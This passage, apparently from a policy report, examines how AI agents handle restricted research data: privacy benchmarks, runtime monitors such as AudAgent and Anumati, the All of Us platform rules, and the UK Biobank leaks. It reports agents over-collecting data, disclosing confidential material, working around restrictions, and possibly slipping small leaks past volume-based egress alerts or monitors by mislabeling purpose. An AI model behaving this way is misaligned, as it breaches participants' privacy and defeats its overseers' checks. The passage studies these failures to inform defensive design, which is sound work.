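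All ten agents did this, in 6.8% (Llama 3.2 3B, the smallest model) to 52.0% (Claude Sonnet 4) of tasks. GPT-5.1 did it in 20.6% of tasks and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 48.2%. Agents that completed more tasks also tended to collect more unneeded data.

In most of these tasks, the agent had no instruction to collect as little as possible, so the rates mainly reflect its default behavior. Zhang and colleagues then gave five of the agents an instruction aimed at the kinds of over-collection in the test. The rate fell to 11.8% for GPT-5.1 and 36.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but all five agents still over-collected at more than half their original rates. A laboratory that only pasted its data agreement into such an agent's instructions should probably expect fewer violations, but should still expect some.

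Confidentiality labels helped even less. Some tasks included material marked confidential, with a warning not to read it. After each task, the researchers asked a question designed to draw out the protected information. Five of the ten agents disclosed it at least three percentage points more often in the labeled tasks than in the rest, and only three disclosed it at least three points less often. GPT-5.1, one of those three, still collected the material after noting the label in its reasoning. The comparison between labeled and unlabeled tasks is weak because they were different tasks.

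A model's behavior can also depend on how the recipient of the data is described. *The Interlocutor Effect* (2026) gives an example in which a model with a written data policy refused to reveal a patient's record. When one sentence was changed to describe the recipient as an automated agent, the model disclosed all nine personal details. One example doesn't show how often this happens, but a laboratory that splits its analysis among several agents should test for it.

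The models in *PrivacyPeek* date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better. In October 2026, Anthropic reported on unintended actions Claude took during evaluations and internal use. In most of them, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

Agents have done better when the data provider's software also enforces the terms. In *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval*, Grunewald, Gentzen and colleagues (2026) set up three data providers whose terms, written in ODRL, limited the user's region, the price, the kind of use and the type of user. Agents running on a small open-weight model had to find a dataset whose terms the user met, agree a contract and download the data. They succeeded in 89% of 600 runs and never obtained data against the terms, even in the 120 runs where no provider's terms allowed the request.

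In another 600 runs, only the user's location varied. The agents should have obtained nothing in 330 of these runs, and they did obtain nothing, largely because the providers' software checked the user's signed credentials before releasing anything. A separate agent that was supposed to verify compliance wrongly approved three of the 330. Grunewald and colleagues deliberately left out what happens to the data after the contract, which is when a disease-only limit mostly applies.

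### AudAgent: a privacy policy as a set of state machines

Zheng, Chen and Hu (2025), in *AUDAGENT*, describe a program that runs beside an agent and compares its handling of data with a privacy policy, the document in which a company explains what it does with users' data. AudAgent works as follows:

1. Four language models each read the policy and turn it into a list of entries. An entry names a type of data, how the company collects it, what for, who else receives it and how long the company keeps it.
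2. AudAgent compares the four lists and keeps the entries that at least three models found.
3. While the agent runs, AudAgent reads the traffic between the agent's program, its model and its tools. Presidio, a Microsoft program that detects personal data in text, picks out items such as names and email addresses.
4. AudAgent labels each item with its type, whether it came directly from the user, whether it is relevant to the task, which tool received it and how much time has passed since the agent first collected it.
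5. An automaton compares the labels with the policy, and AudAgent shows any violation in a browser window. It can also block the step.

AudAgent builds an automaton for each type of data in the policy. An automaton is always in one of a few states and can move to another only under set conditions. Suppose a policy lets an agent collect email addresses from users, use them for the task, share them with Google Workspace and keep them for 30 days. When a user types an address, the automaton moves to "collected". It moves to "processed" when the agent uses the address for the task, and to "disclosed" if the agent sends it to Google Workspace within the 30 days. If the agent sends the address to a search engine instead, the automaton has no permitted move, and AudAgent reports a violation. AudAgent also reports any sensitive data that has no entry in the policy.

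The vote in step 2 is meant to make the list of entries more reliable. If each of M models judges an entry correctly with probability a, and m of them include it, the probability that the entry belongs in the list is

1 / (1 + ((1 − a) / a)^(2m − M)).

With a = 0.8 and three votes out of four, the probability that an entry belongs is 94%. The formula assumes that the models err independently and that an entry is as likely to belong as not before the vote. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is idealized, since models may share training data. A vague clause could also easily lead all four to the same error.

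Voting has another drawback for data agreements. Only DeepSeek found an entry about temporary chats buried in the retention section of OpenAI's policy, so the vote would have removed it. This is fairly harmless for a privacy policy, because dropping a permission makes AudAgent stricter. But many clauses in a data agreement are prohibitions, and the vote would remove any that only one model noticed. GPT-4.1's results on consent forms suggest that models easily miss unusual restrictions. It would be safer to keep every prohibition that any model finds and require a majority only for permissions.

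### What the AudAgent tests measured

In the first demonstration, an agent running on Claude had to find more contact details for a man called Bob. The user had forbidden it to send certain personal email addresses to outside tools. The agent included one in a web search, and AudAgent flagged it.

Zheng and colleagues then gave a US Social Security number to four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and asked them to search for it or save it to a file. All four refused to put the number in a web search. When the researchers disguised the search tool as a tool for saving files, the Claude and Gemini agents used the tool without a warning, the DeepSeek agent asked for confirmation and the GPT-4o agent refused. AudAgent blocked the disclosure in every case, but only because the researchers had added a rule about Social Security numbers, which none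 of the four companies' privacy policies had.

These are demonstrations on a few prompts, and they don't show how often AudAgent would catch violations in ordinary use. The closest measurement is of how well it detects personal data, on 100 examples from each of two public test sets:

| Test set | Share of personal data that AudAgent found | Share of its detections that were correct |
|---|---|---|
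| Promptfoo | 75% | 86% |
| Presidio-research | 52% | 64% |

AudAgent therefore missed a quarter of the personal data in one set and almost half in the other. An item it misses never reaches an automaton, so the agent can send it anywhere. Zheng and colleagues prove that a run complies with the policy if the automata accept it, but this guarantee applies only to the run as AudAgent labeled it, which leaves out any data it missed. AudAgent added 0.12 to 0.51 seconds to a task that took a few seconds.

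### Anumati: a recorded reason for every action

AudAgent watches an agent from outside, whereas Anumati (Kadaboina, 2026) requires the agent to keep a record of how it applied the terms. Kadaboina designed it for agents that call services run by other organizations. He had earlier built a system that recorded which version of a company's terms each user had accepted. The typical user spent less than four seconds on the acceptance screen, so the records proved that users had accepted the terms, but not that they had read or followed them.

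Under Anumati, a service publishes its terms as a numbered version with a digital fingerprint, which changes if anyone alters the text. Each clause is a permission, a prohibition or an obligation and has its own identifier. Before using the service, the agent reads every clause and records whether it understands the clause and whether it disputes it. The agent then accepts the terms, rejects them or accepts them in part. If it disputes a clause, the service blocks only the functions that the clause governs.

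The agent also writes a record before each action that cites the relevant clause, gives a decision ("permit", "deny" or "escalate") and explains it in a sentence or two. Kadaboina calls these records proof of adherence. In the stricter of two modes, the service makes the decision and the agent has to wait for it.

When the service changes its terms, the agent finds the new version the next time it fetches the service's description. It identifies the changed clauses and files a new acceptance that links to the old one, which stays on record. The old acceptance can lapse as soon as the terms change, which would stop a long task partway through. Kadaboina leaves open whether there should be a grace period. The agent must also accept the terms again if its model, tools or instructions change, since a different model might read the same clause differently.

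This would be useful for research data because the rules can change during a project. NIH's March 2025 notice changed what laboratories could do with generative AI when many already held dbGaP data. With Anumati, an agent would have had to process the new rule before continuing, and an investigator could later see which version applied to each step. But somebody would first have had to turn NIH's prose into clauses. For dbGaP data, the agent's acceptance also couldn't replace the university's signature.

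Anumati could in principle supply the conditions of use that the Synapse connector leaves out, because Kadaboina specified a version for MCP. But his design attaches clauses to tools, and the same Synapse tool fetches the records of every dataset. Sage Bionetworks would need to attach the clauses to datasets instead.

### What exists of Anumati

Kadaboina wrote software, with 35 tests, that computes the fingerprints and checks that the records link together correctly. He also described the process in a formal model and used a program to search it for errors. The search covered three changes of terms, two changes to the agent and four action records per acceptance. The model met all nine requirements, including that an agent never uses a service without a recorded acceptance. This shows that the design is consistent within those bounds, but not that an agent will read a clause correctly.

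The only working demonstration has two agents, both running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. A marketing agent made two requests for a data-analysis agent to combine customers' session data, under terms that prohibited this for behavioral profiling. The marketing agent's own software denied the request with the purpose "behavioural_profiling", but the one with the purpose "statistical_analysis" went through. The agents communicated through the Agent2Agent protocol, and Kadaboina did not demonstrate the MCP version. The software that checks the records can't yet verify the digital signatures meant to protect them from tampering.

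The demonstration also shows the design's main weakness, which is that it relies on the agent to label its own requests correctly. The software denied the first request because the caller had labeled it as profiling. If the agent had called the same work "statistical_analysis", the request would have gone through. Kadaboina acknowledges that the design assumes good faith, and that a malicious agent could record that it understood a prohibition and then violate it. He argues that such a record would at least make the bad faith easier to demonstrate. In a laboratory, the more likely problem is an honest agent that misreads a clause and records a mistaken explanation of why each violation was permitted.

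### Three limits turned into checks

Zheng and colleagues built AudAgent for companies' privacy policies, and Kadaboina built Anumati for services' terms of use. Neither tool was designed for limits that come from research participants' consent, and as of early December 2026 no newer agent monitor appears to have been. A laboratory that wanted to adapt them would have to restate each limit as something a program can test:

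| Limit | Check | What the log must contain |
|---|---|---|
| Only approved users may receive the data | Every recipient of data from the study is on the approved list | Each transfer, the dataset it came from and the recipient |
| The laboratory must destroy the data by a set date | Every copy has a deletion entry by that date, and nobody opens one afterwards | Each copy that anyone makes, opens or deletes |
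| The data are for diabetes research only | Every analysis is research on diabetes or a related condition | The purpose of each analysis |

A log can record everything the first two checks need, because each transfer or deletion happens at a specific time and acts on specific data. AudAgent can almost perform the recipient check already, but it would need three changes.

Presidio looks for details such as names and email addresses, which repositories have already removed from most research data. A table of glucose values and genetic variants might go unlabeled. It would be better to label everything that comes from a controlled file, whatever it contains, and to apply the same label to any file the agent makes from it.

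Second, AudAgent records the tool that received the data, which is Gmail in one of Zheng and colleagues' examples. But the laboratory needs to know which colleague received the email.

The third change matters most under NIH's rules. AudAgent treats the agent's model as part of the agent, so it counts data sent to the model as collected rather than disclosed to an outsider. NIH considers sending the data a violation if the model is a public AI tool. The laboratory could address this with a rule that forbids collecting participants' records, like AudAgent's rule for Social Security numbers. AudAgent would then stop the records before they were sent to the model.

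*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of runtime checks, notes that the location of a check determines which operations it can detect and which effects it can block. A check that covers only the agent's listed tools won't detect a script that opens its own network connection. A secure research platform can apply the check at its own boundary, where all exports have to pass.

AudAgent is less useful for checking deletion. It starts a timer when the agent first collects an item and checks the timer only when the item reappears in the traffic. It can therefore report an agent that uses a participant's record after the deadline, but not a copy that sits untouched in a folder. Anumati could record the duty to delete and the agent's statement that it had done so, but the statement isn't evidence that the file is gone. The laboratory would need a file system log that lists every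 copy, including backups that the university's computers make automatically. Setting up this log is tedious but requires no judgment about what the researchers meant.

### Why purpose does not appear in the log

The third check fails because the log doesn't reliably record purpose. Testing which genetic variants predict kidney failure is arguably research on a related condition if the laboratory wants to understand a complication of diabetes, but probably not if it wants a general test for kidney disease, and the log could be identical in both cases.

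AudAgent doesn't attempt this distinction. It classifies purpose only as "relevant" or "irrelevant", and data count as relevant if the agent later uses them in the task. If an agent working on diabetes began studying dementia, its use of the dementia diagnoses would make them relevant. This is understandable in a tool for privacy policies, which often describe purposes as vaguely as "to provide and improve our services", but it makes the label useless for enforcing a disease-only limit.

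*Runtime Compliance Verification for AI Agents* (Kahani, Barati and Addae, 2026) comes closer with C-Trace, a monitor for four rules in the European Union's data protection law: consent, purpose limitation, data minimization and erasure. C-Trace keeps a history of the session, so it can block a marketing email if the customer never agreed to marketing. It checks the customer's own consent, as recorded by an application, not a form that a research participant signed years ago.

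The researchers tested C-Trace on four agents with 400 hostile conversations each, after setting the agents up not to refuse requests. When C-Trace correctly identified every type of data, it blocked every violation. When they made it miss 10% of the types, up to 12% of the violations of a given kind got through.

The purpose check doesn't examine the data, so the missed data didn't affect it. A developer assigns purposes to each tool in advance, and C-Trace adds any purpose that the request names. This works for a tool that sends marketing emails, which has one obvious purpose, but a statistics program can analyze data on any disease. In the test's medical agent, the declared purposes were treatment, research and billing, so a diabetes analysis and a dementia analysis would both have counted as research.

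Kahani and colleagues also had a language model judge violations independently, using the text of the law. It agreed with their scoring on all of the erasure violations, 91% of the purpose violations and 71% of the consent violations. There was more disagreement about purpose than about erasure, even though the cases were simple and the purposes were as distinct as customer support and marketing.

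Other designs have the same difficulty. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026), the purpose rule checks only that the purpose field is filled in before the agent starts. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) compares each tool call with the user's current request, which could stop an agent from emailing results when the user had asked only for a chart. But the paper states that this comparison doesn't prove that every later use of the returned data fits a privacy purpose.

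A second AI model could compare each planned analysis with the research use statement and would probably catch obvious drift, such as the dementia test. But this comparison requires judgment, and the second model could be wrong in the same way as the agent. Grunewald and colleagues warn of this risk when the checker uses the same model as the agents it checks. Their checker made occasional errors even about whether one place lies inside another.

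The laboratory can still use the log to decide when to ask a person. A program can block an unapproved transfer, but an outcome variable that isn't on the approved list should only pause the run and send the plan to the principal investigator. Anumati's "escalate" decision could be used for this, and the investigator could learn from the agent's recorded reason what it was trying to do. The investigator should compare the plan itself with the research use statement, because an agent that has drifted into dementia research will probably record a reason that sounds sensible.

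## The All of Us Researcher Workbench: analysis inside a monitored platform

On a secure research platform, researchers analyze data on the data holder's servers, so the holder builds the monitor and keeps the log. A laboratory that downloads its data has to do both itself. The platform also makes an agent's leftover files easier to deal with. A file called "combined_clean", for example, stays on the platform, and deleting the workspace (the area that holds one project) deletes it too.

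The All of Us Research Program, an NIH effort to collect health data from at least a million people living in the United States, runs a monitored platform for analysis called the Researcher Workbench. On June 30, 2026, the program released data from more than 747,000 participants, according to NIH (2026). The release includes more than 535,000 whole genomes, linked to nearly 482,000 electronic health records. NIH calls it the largest database of its kind in the world and says nearly 23,000 researchers have worked with the program's data.

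### Approval for the person instead of the project

The All of Us Research Program's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe how a researcher gets access:

1. The researcher's institution signs an agreement with the program, which takes anywhere from a few days to a year.
2. The researcher creates an account and proves their identity through Login.gov or ID.me, two online identity services.
3. The researcher completes training in responsible research, with an extra course for the Controlled Tier, which holds the genomic data.
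4. The researcher signs a code of conduct and renews the account every year.
5. For each project, the researcher opens a workspace and describes its purpose, and the program publishes the description.

The program authorizes users rather than individual projects, so no committee approves a project before it starts. It calls this model a "data passport", which is unrelated to the GA4GH Passport. If the diabetes laboratory were using All of Us data and its agent found a lead about dementia, the head of the laboratory could open a second workspace, describe a dementia study and begin immediately. With dbGaP data, the laboratory would have to submit a new request and wait weeks. Researchers who can start a new study immediately have much less reason to let an agent continue without asking, but someone still has to notice that the research question has changed.

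Checks on a project's purpose come later, from a Resource Access Board that includes privacy experts, ethics experts and participant representatives. The board audits workspaces routinely and reviews any project that a member of the public questions. It can request changes or recommend that the program end the project or disable the researcher's account.

### What the July 2026 code says about AI tools

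The All of Us Research Program's *Code of Conduct* (2026), dated July 24, adds a clause on AI that was not in the program's *Data User Code of Conduct* (2023). Researchers may not give platform access to any AI tool that "could result in the export of participant-level data" or in another violation of the code. They also take full responsibility for any outside tool they use.

Neither the code nor the FAQs mention agents. The All of Us Research Program's *Glossary* (2026) defines an authorized user as "a person", so an agent can't have its own account, and the code forbids researchers from sharing their logins. An agent working inside a researcher's session isn't clearly sharing a login, and the AI clause implies that some AI tools may have access. But the word "could" in that clause is broad, since almost any agent that runs code and has an internet connection could export a record. The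 safest reading is that the clause allows an agent whose model runs on the platform and that can't send data out.

The All of Us FAQs allow researchers to use AI on participants' records inside the platform, but sending individual-level data to any outside system is a violation, "even if the data is not stored or used". The FAQs give ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Gemini as examples. The rule also bars a laboratory from sending this data to a private service under contract, a possibility that NIH's notice on dbGaP data left open.

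The program is also stricter than NIH's notice about trained models. The notice covers generative models, but All of Us researchers currently can't export any model trained on participant-level data. Read literally, this rule would cover even the laboratory's formula for diabetes risk.

Four other rules matter for an agent:

- **Outside data.** Researchers may import data if they have the right to use them and have removed identifying information. The limits on each source still apply to anything the agent makes by pooling them.
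- **Linkage.** Researchers need the board's permission to link a participant's record to a record from another source. An agent that checked whether anyone appeared in both an imported study and All of Us would be attempting such a link.
- **Minimum data.** Researchers must use only the data their research requires. The agents in the *PrivacyPeek* tests often collected more than they needed, which would violate this rule even if nothing left the platform.
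- **Small counts.** Researchers may not publish or distribute statistics on fewer than 20 participants without permission.

All of Us documents differ on the small-count rule. The policy summary bars counts from 1 to 20, while the code and the FAQs allow exactly 20. An agent should use the stricter version. The rule also covers counts that a reader could work out. If the laboratory reports 500 participants with diabetes and 488 of them without a certain variant, anyone can calculate that 12 carry it. For allele counts, the minimum is 40, because each person has two alleles.

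### How an egress alert works

The Workbench runs on software from the health technology company Verily. Verily's *Perimeter policy* describes a boundary that stops researchers from copying data directly to cloud storage outside it or opening the stored data on their own computers. Some routes out of the boundary stay open so researchers can see their results, and the platform monitors these routes for unusual amounts of egress (data leaving the platform).

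Attempted downloads are the most common cause of an alert, according to the All of Us Research Program's *Egress Alert Policy*. Alerts can also come from a query with a very large result, a long error message, a notebook full of printed tables or a command that prints too much. The platform then shuts down the virtual machine that caused the alert, and the researcher receives a form with questions about whether they were active at the time, which query they ran, and whether any participant-level data left the platform. The security team can compare the answers with its logs. If the data volume was high, the program disables the researcher's account until the team has reviewed the case.

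Researchers can apply for an exemption to download large files of permitted statistics. According to the All of Us Research Program's *Large Download Requests* page, an exemption lasts 48 hours and covers one user and one workspace. An agent running in that workspace during those 48 hours would presumably have the same exemption.

Agents are likely to trigger false alarms because they often print tables to see what is in them. The form is also written as if a person had been at the keyboard. If the agent ran overnight, the head of the laboratory would need the agent's log to answer the form's questions. Disabling the researcher's account would also stop their other projects.

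A bigger problem is that the alerts depend on volume. Suppose an agent sends 20 participants' records, each 100 characters long, to an outside model at each of 500 steps. It would send 10,000 records in total, but only about one megabyte of data. The program doesn't publish its threshold, but an alert designed for bulk downloads could easily miss this. Verily acknowledges that its perimeters "aren't airtight" and that researchers can slowly remove small amounts of data.

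The program advises researchers who keep triggering alerts to print less and work with smaller subsets. This is sensible advice for a person, but an agent that followed it to avoid being shut down would also keep any leak below the alert threshold, even if it never intended to hide one.

### An agent inside the platform and an agent outside it

The diabetes laboratory could run its agent on the platform in two ways. The easier one is to use a coding agent whose model runs on an AI company's servers. Apps created on Verily's platform after April 2026 come with Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI installed, according to Verily's *Use Claude and Gemini*. Verily's *Use Workbench AI apps* describes how Claude Code can also query a workspace's tables through an MCP server. Researchers sign in with their own Anthropic accounts. If a query returns participants' records, those records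 go to Anthropic, and the All of Us rules forbid sending them there.

It is unclear whether All of Us workspaces have these tools. The app list in the All of Us Research Program's *Researcher Workbench* guide doesn't include the AI app, and Verily lets data holders restrict which apps a workspace offers. If the coding agents are available, the program's advice to prefer preinstalled tools could mislead researchers into thinking the program has approved the agents for use with participants' records.

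The laboratory could instead run an open-weight model on a machine inside its workspace, which would keep the prompts on the platform. The program offers machines with suitable processors but warns that they are expensive. The agent may still have internet access. Verily's *Governance overview* describes a network policy that cuts off direct internet access for machines running batch jobs, but the policy doesn't cover the interactive apps where an agent would normally work. The laboratory would have to block the apps' internet access itself.

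Alternatively, the agent could stay outside the platform and never receive participants' records. It would write a script, a researcher would read it and run it on the platform, and the agent would get back a summary table that met the small-count rule. The researcher can check every step this way, but a run of 200 steps needs 200 handovers, and after the first thirty or so the researcher may be approving scripts without reading them.

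| Breach | Model at an AI company, agent on the platform | Model and agent both on the platform | Agent outside, receiving only summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI company receives participants' records | Happens whenever the agent prints them | Stopped | Stopped if the researcher checks each output |
| Somebody downloads records in bulk | Alert likely | Alert likely | Alert likely |
| Records leave in many small outputs | Missed | Missed if the agent has internet access | Depends on the researcher's checks |
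| Several permitted tables together reveal a small count | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| The agent links participants to imported records | Missed until an audit | Missed until an audit | Missed unless the researcher notices it in the script |
| The research departs from its stated purpose | Missed until an audit | Missed until an audit | Missed until an audit |

Leaks that result from combining tables are hard to prevent because each table can be acceptable by itself. Suppose the agent reports the average blood sugar of 1,204 participants, then excludes people over 88 and reports the average of the remaining 1,203. Anyone with both tables can calculate the excluded person's blood sugar. To prevent this, a program would have to compare each new export with all the earlier ones. An agent that tries sixty group definitions in an afternoon may well produce such a pair of tables by accident, though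 a researcher who defines three groups in a month probably won't.

Nothing in the table blocks an analysis done for a forbidden purpose. Verily's software comes closest, with a form that researchers must fill in when they add data to a workspace. Verily's *Release notes* (2026) say the form helps data stewards review workspaces for compliance. The software also attaches a dataset's technical policies to the workspace permanently, even if the researcher later deletes the dataset. The limits on place and people therefore apply to anything the agent makes there, whatever it names the file. But these policies don't check the purpose of an analysis, such as whether a regression is about diabetes or dementia.

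Some of the program's own limits are even harder to check. For example, the code forbids research that stigmatizes a group, but an agent comparing diabetes rates between ancestral groups might reach either a medically useful conclusion or a stigmatizing one from the same numbers.

The platform makes an audit more informative because the program logs and monitors the work. Reviewers may be able to examine analyses that an agent tried and discarded, which NIH can't do once a laboratory has downloaded dbGaP data. With an outside agent, reviewers would have the scripts but not the agent's reasons for writing them, and they couldn't monitor what it later did with the exported tables.

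### The agent that DNAnexus supplies

The platform's operator can also provide the agent. DNAnexus, whose software runs the research platform of the British health database UK Biobank, offers one that builds groups of participants and explores a dataset in response to plain-language questions. A user first has the dataset indexed, and the agent's output is "strictly limited to indexed data", according to DNAnexus' *Omics Data Agent*. This agent can do much less than Claude Code, which can write and run almost any program.

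Most of the limits DNAnexus lists concern accuracy. The agent may answer the same question differently on different days, complex prompts can have unexpected results, and a qualified professional has to verify everything. Users may not enter identifying information. DNAnexus doesn't use the conversations for training, but it doesn't specify where the underlying language model runs or describe any check of a user's question against the dataset's consent limits.

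Only the user can see conversation histories, and only within the agent's interface. This could make an audit difficult, since repeating the user's question might produce a different answer. DNAnexus' *Acceptable Use Policy (AUP) for TRE* (2026), which covers its secure research platforms, partly compensates by allowing the company to log commands, file access and export attempts. DNAnexus keeps any such logs for at least a year for the institution that manages the platform, but it disclaims any duty to monitor or enforce that institution's data use agreements. The institution therefore has to read the logs itself, and they may show which records the agent opened but not why.

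### Sending the question to the data provider's agent

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, propose that outsiders' agents should never touch the most sensitive data. The team, from Google DeepMind, published the proposal in September. A data provider would run its own certified agents, and an outside agent would send them hypotheses to test:

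1. The outside agent plans the research, identifies the dataset it needs and negotiates a specific task with the provider.
2. It submits a request with digital credentials, and the provider matches the request to a list of uses it has already approved.
3. The two sides conclude a computable data use agreement, which is a contract written as software. It automatically checks the requester's ethical permissions, insurance, computing budget and payment. Some requests also go to a human reviewer.
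4. The provider's agent runs the analysis in a secure enclave, which is hardware that isolates the data from the rest of the computer. It has only the permissions the task needs, and it shuts down when the task is finished.
5. The provider reviews the results and applies privacy protections before releasing them.

For the diabetes laboratory, the main benefit would come at step 2. The outside agent would have to give the provider a purpose for each question, so it would need to make a separate request for the dementia test. On the Workbench, a drifting agent can run that test without telling anybody. The provider would still depend on the outside agent to describe its purpose honestly, and a series of acceptable diabetes questions could add up to a dementia study.

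The protections in step 5 could also limit slow leaks. Tomašev and colleagues suggest differential privacy, which adds random noise to results so that they reveal little about any one person. Including or excluding one participant can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. In the simplest accounting, the ε values of successive answers add up, and the provider stops answering when the total reaches a set budget.

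Asking more questions therefore makes each answer less accurate. If the budget is 1 and the agent asks 100 questions, each gets an ε of 0.01. The standard method for protecting a count would then change each answer by 100 participants on average. That hardly matters for a count of 50,000 people with diabetes, but it makes a count of 60 people with a rare disease useless. More careful accounting reduces the noise but doesn't remove the trade-off.

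Under the computable agreement, software can easily check a payment, an insurance policy or a signed ethics approval. Matching a request to the approved uses is harder, because whoever writes the list still has to decide what "related conditions" covers. The requirement for specific tasks is also awkward for exploratory research, because the best next question often depends on an unexpected result, and each such question would need another request.

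Outside researchers would also have to trust an analysis they couldn't inspect. If the glucose column changed units in 2009 and the provider's agent missed it, the laboratory would get a wrong answer and have no data to check it against. Certification might help, but somebody would first have to define what a certified agent must be able to do. A company might also hesitate to send its best hypothesis to a provider that could be a competitor.

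NIH lets approved researchers download de-identified genomic data and hasn't ruled out every agent that might analyze them. Tomašev and colleagues therefore go too far when they justify the design partly by arguing that US and European privacy law strictly prohibits exposing this kind of data directly to outside agents. The better argument is that the provider can control its own agent more easily than thousands of agents run by other people.

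All of Us may also struggle to pay for the agents, enclaves and reviewers, because its budget fell by 72% between the 2023 and 2026 fiscal years, according to Friends of All of Us (2026). This advocacy group, which is asking Congress for more money, warns that the $113.8 million proposed for 2027 would cover little beyond data security and basic maintenance. Tomašev and colleagues propose that requesters compensate data providers, for example through royalties. But All of Us currently provides its data for free, partly to give small universities the same access as large ones, and charging for each question would put small universities at a disadvantage again.

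## UK Biobank: restricted data re-shared by approved researchers

UK Biobank holds genetic, lifestyle and health data on 500,000 British volunteers, who agreed to let researchers anywhere in the world use the data for health research in the public interest. From 2012, approved researchers could download de-identified copies to their own computers. In 2024, UK Biobank moved most work onto a secure research platform. In the spring of 2026, it became public that researchers had posted participants' records on GitHub, a code-sharing website, and that sellers had listed records on a Chinese marketplace. The published accounts of both leaks describe the actions of people, not AI agents.

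### Records published along with code

Journals commonly require researchers to publish their analysis code so that others can repeat the work. A researcher who uploads a whole project folder to GitHub also makes public any data in it. UK Biobank confirmed that researchers had sometimes done this by accident, according to Digital Health's *De-identified UK Biobank health data accidentally published online*. The Guardian had reported on March 14 that it had found dozens of exposures. One file contained millions of hospital diagnoses, with dates, for more than 400,000 participants, over 80% of the total.

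UK Biobank had by then sent at least 80 legal takedown notices. That figure probably understates the problem, because UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* gives two ways to get a file removed, a legal notice or voluntary removal by the researcher. Luc Rocher of the University of Oxford, who keeps a count of known exposures, said in June in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security* that the data had leaked publicly "hundreds of times in the past year". The totals differ partly because some people may count files and others notices.

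UK Biobank was already looking for these files and having them removed, but most participants learned of the problem from the press. Removing the files doesn't recover copies that other people have made.

The leaks were possible because so many researchers held copies of the data. In its June report (UK Biobank, 2026), the Oversight Committee counted about 1,500 institutions that had been allowed to download data before the 2024 change. About 700 institutions had not confirmed that they had deleted their copies, although their contracts required deletion at the end of each project. The committee's main remedy is to get rid of these copies so that researchers can't accidentally publish them.

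### Three listings on Xianyu

On April 14, 2026, an anonymous researcher, presumably in China, emailed UK Biobank to report that somebody was selling participants' records on Xianyu, a consumer marketplace owned by Alibaba. Staff searched the site and found more than 160 listings, from about 100 sellers, that might involve UK Biobank data. Three appeared to offer participants' records, while most offered either help with analysis or summary statistics that anyone could download for free.

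The first listing advertised tables covering all 500,000 participants, including coded diagnoses. Staff posed as a buyer, and the seller sent screenshots containing part of the data. UK Biobank could compare the participant ID numbers in a screenshot with those it had issued to each project, so even a small sample could reveal which project the data came from.

The first listing led to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's principal investigator said a postgraduate who wasn't registered on the project had used a colleague's account to export the data. The third listing led to Tongji Hospital, where a temporary employee had also used a registered researcher's account.

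The second listing is still unexplained. A screenshot in it matched a project that Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital was running with the China-Japan Union Hospital, but the dataset the seller gave the investigator at Chao-Yang matched a different project, led by the Shanghai Ninth People's Hospital. The UK government initially named three institutions, Second Xiangya, Chao-Yang and China-Japan Union, and the investigation later extended to several more.

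So in at least two of the three cases, the seller was not an approved researcher. The committee also relied heavily on the hospitals' accounts, which it could do little to verify.

The committee gives no dates for the exports or the first listings, so it is unclear how long the records were for sale. UK Biobank was paying a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but neither the company nor UK Biobank's other controls raised an alert about the listings. A risk expert hired by the committee concluded that UK Biobank might never have known about them without the tip-off.

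UK Biobank opened an investigation within an hour of the tip-off and notified the data protection regulator in three days, but its full board didn't hear about it for a week. Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank believes that nobody bought the data. The last letters to participants went out on May 7, 23 days after the tip-off. By May 22, 158 of the about 425,000 participants whom UK Biobank could contact had confirmed that they were withdrawing.

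### How tables left a platform that blocked downloads

Since August 2024, the platform had marked all files from UK Biobank as non-downloadable. Researchers could still download files they had made themselves, because they needed to take out results such as summary statistics for a paper. The contents of these files were not checked, so a user could open a table of participants' records, change it slightly, save it under a new name and download it as if it were a research result.

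UK Biobank believes this happened in all three cases. Its rules forbade it, and registered researchers had to complete training on their obligations before they got access, but the software didn't enforce the rules. Somebody using a colleague's account might never have taken the training. The diabetes laboratory's "combined_clean" file could have left the platform the same way.

UK Biobank already knew about this gap. Its procurement notice, *Airlock Software for Research Analysis Platform* (2025), shows that on April 23, 2025, exactly a year before it had to shut the platform down, it was exploring software to check outgoing files. It had also agreed with the government and NHS England in 2025 to keep family doctors' records off the platform until such checks were in place, but hospital diagnoses stayed on it.

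### The closure and the check on outgoing files

UK Biobank suspended all access on April 23, stopping analyses still running. It told 28,582 researchers that it expected to reopen in early May. Measures planned during the suspension included a limit on the size of files researchers can export, according to PHG Foundation's *What the UK Biobank data exposure should mean*.

A limit on file size can stop someone from taking a very large file, but it is a crude way to protect tables. Ten columns of short codes for 500,000 people would fill roughly 30 megabytes, while a legitimate table of results for ten million genetic variants can be many times larger. A limit low enough to block the table of codes would therefore also block the table of results.

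The more important change is an output check, often called an airlock, which holds each outgoing file until a person or program has examined its contents. Checking everything by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, according to an estimate in the committee's report, so UK Biobank plans to start with a small manual service and then automate it. In the automated version, one system receives the files and an AI-based "decision engine" assesses whether they contain participants' records.

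According to UK Biobank's chief executive, Rory Collins (2026, *UKB-RAP*), the plan was to reopen in stages from September. Researchers would not be able to download anything at first. The manual check would begin later in 2026, and the automated one would follow by early 2027. The committee's detailed schedule is less optimistic, with the decision engine ready between April and June 2027.

The reopening has already been delayed. UK Biobank's *When will the UKB-RAP re-open?* sets three conditions: outside experts must confirm that the platform is secure, the bodies that supply health records must approve it, and each institution must be up to date with its training, reports and deletions. By October 22, a cybersecurity firm had given its assurance, but UK Biobank was still waiting for approval from the government and the health data bodies, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查*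 (2026), a Chinese news report from November. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026), an announcement of a December 16 meeting, mentions a "staged reopening" but gives no date.

The committee is too confident in expecting that a repeat of the April incident "should no longer be possible" once an output check is running. A check would probably stop a plain table like the ones on Xianyu, but somebody determined to take records could photograph a screen or hide values in a file that looks like a set of results. The committee itself warns that people might be able to recover participants' records from an AI model trained on them, and a checker can't see those records by reading the model's weights.

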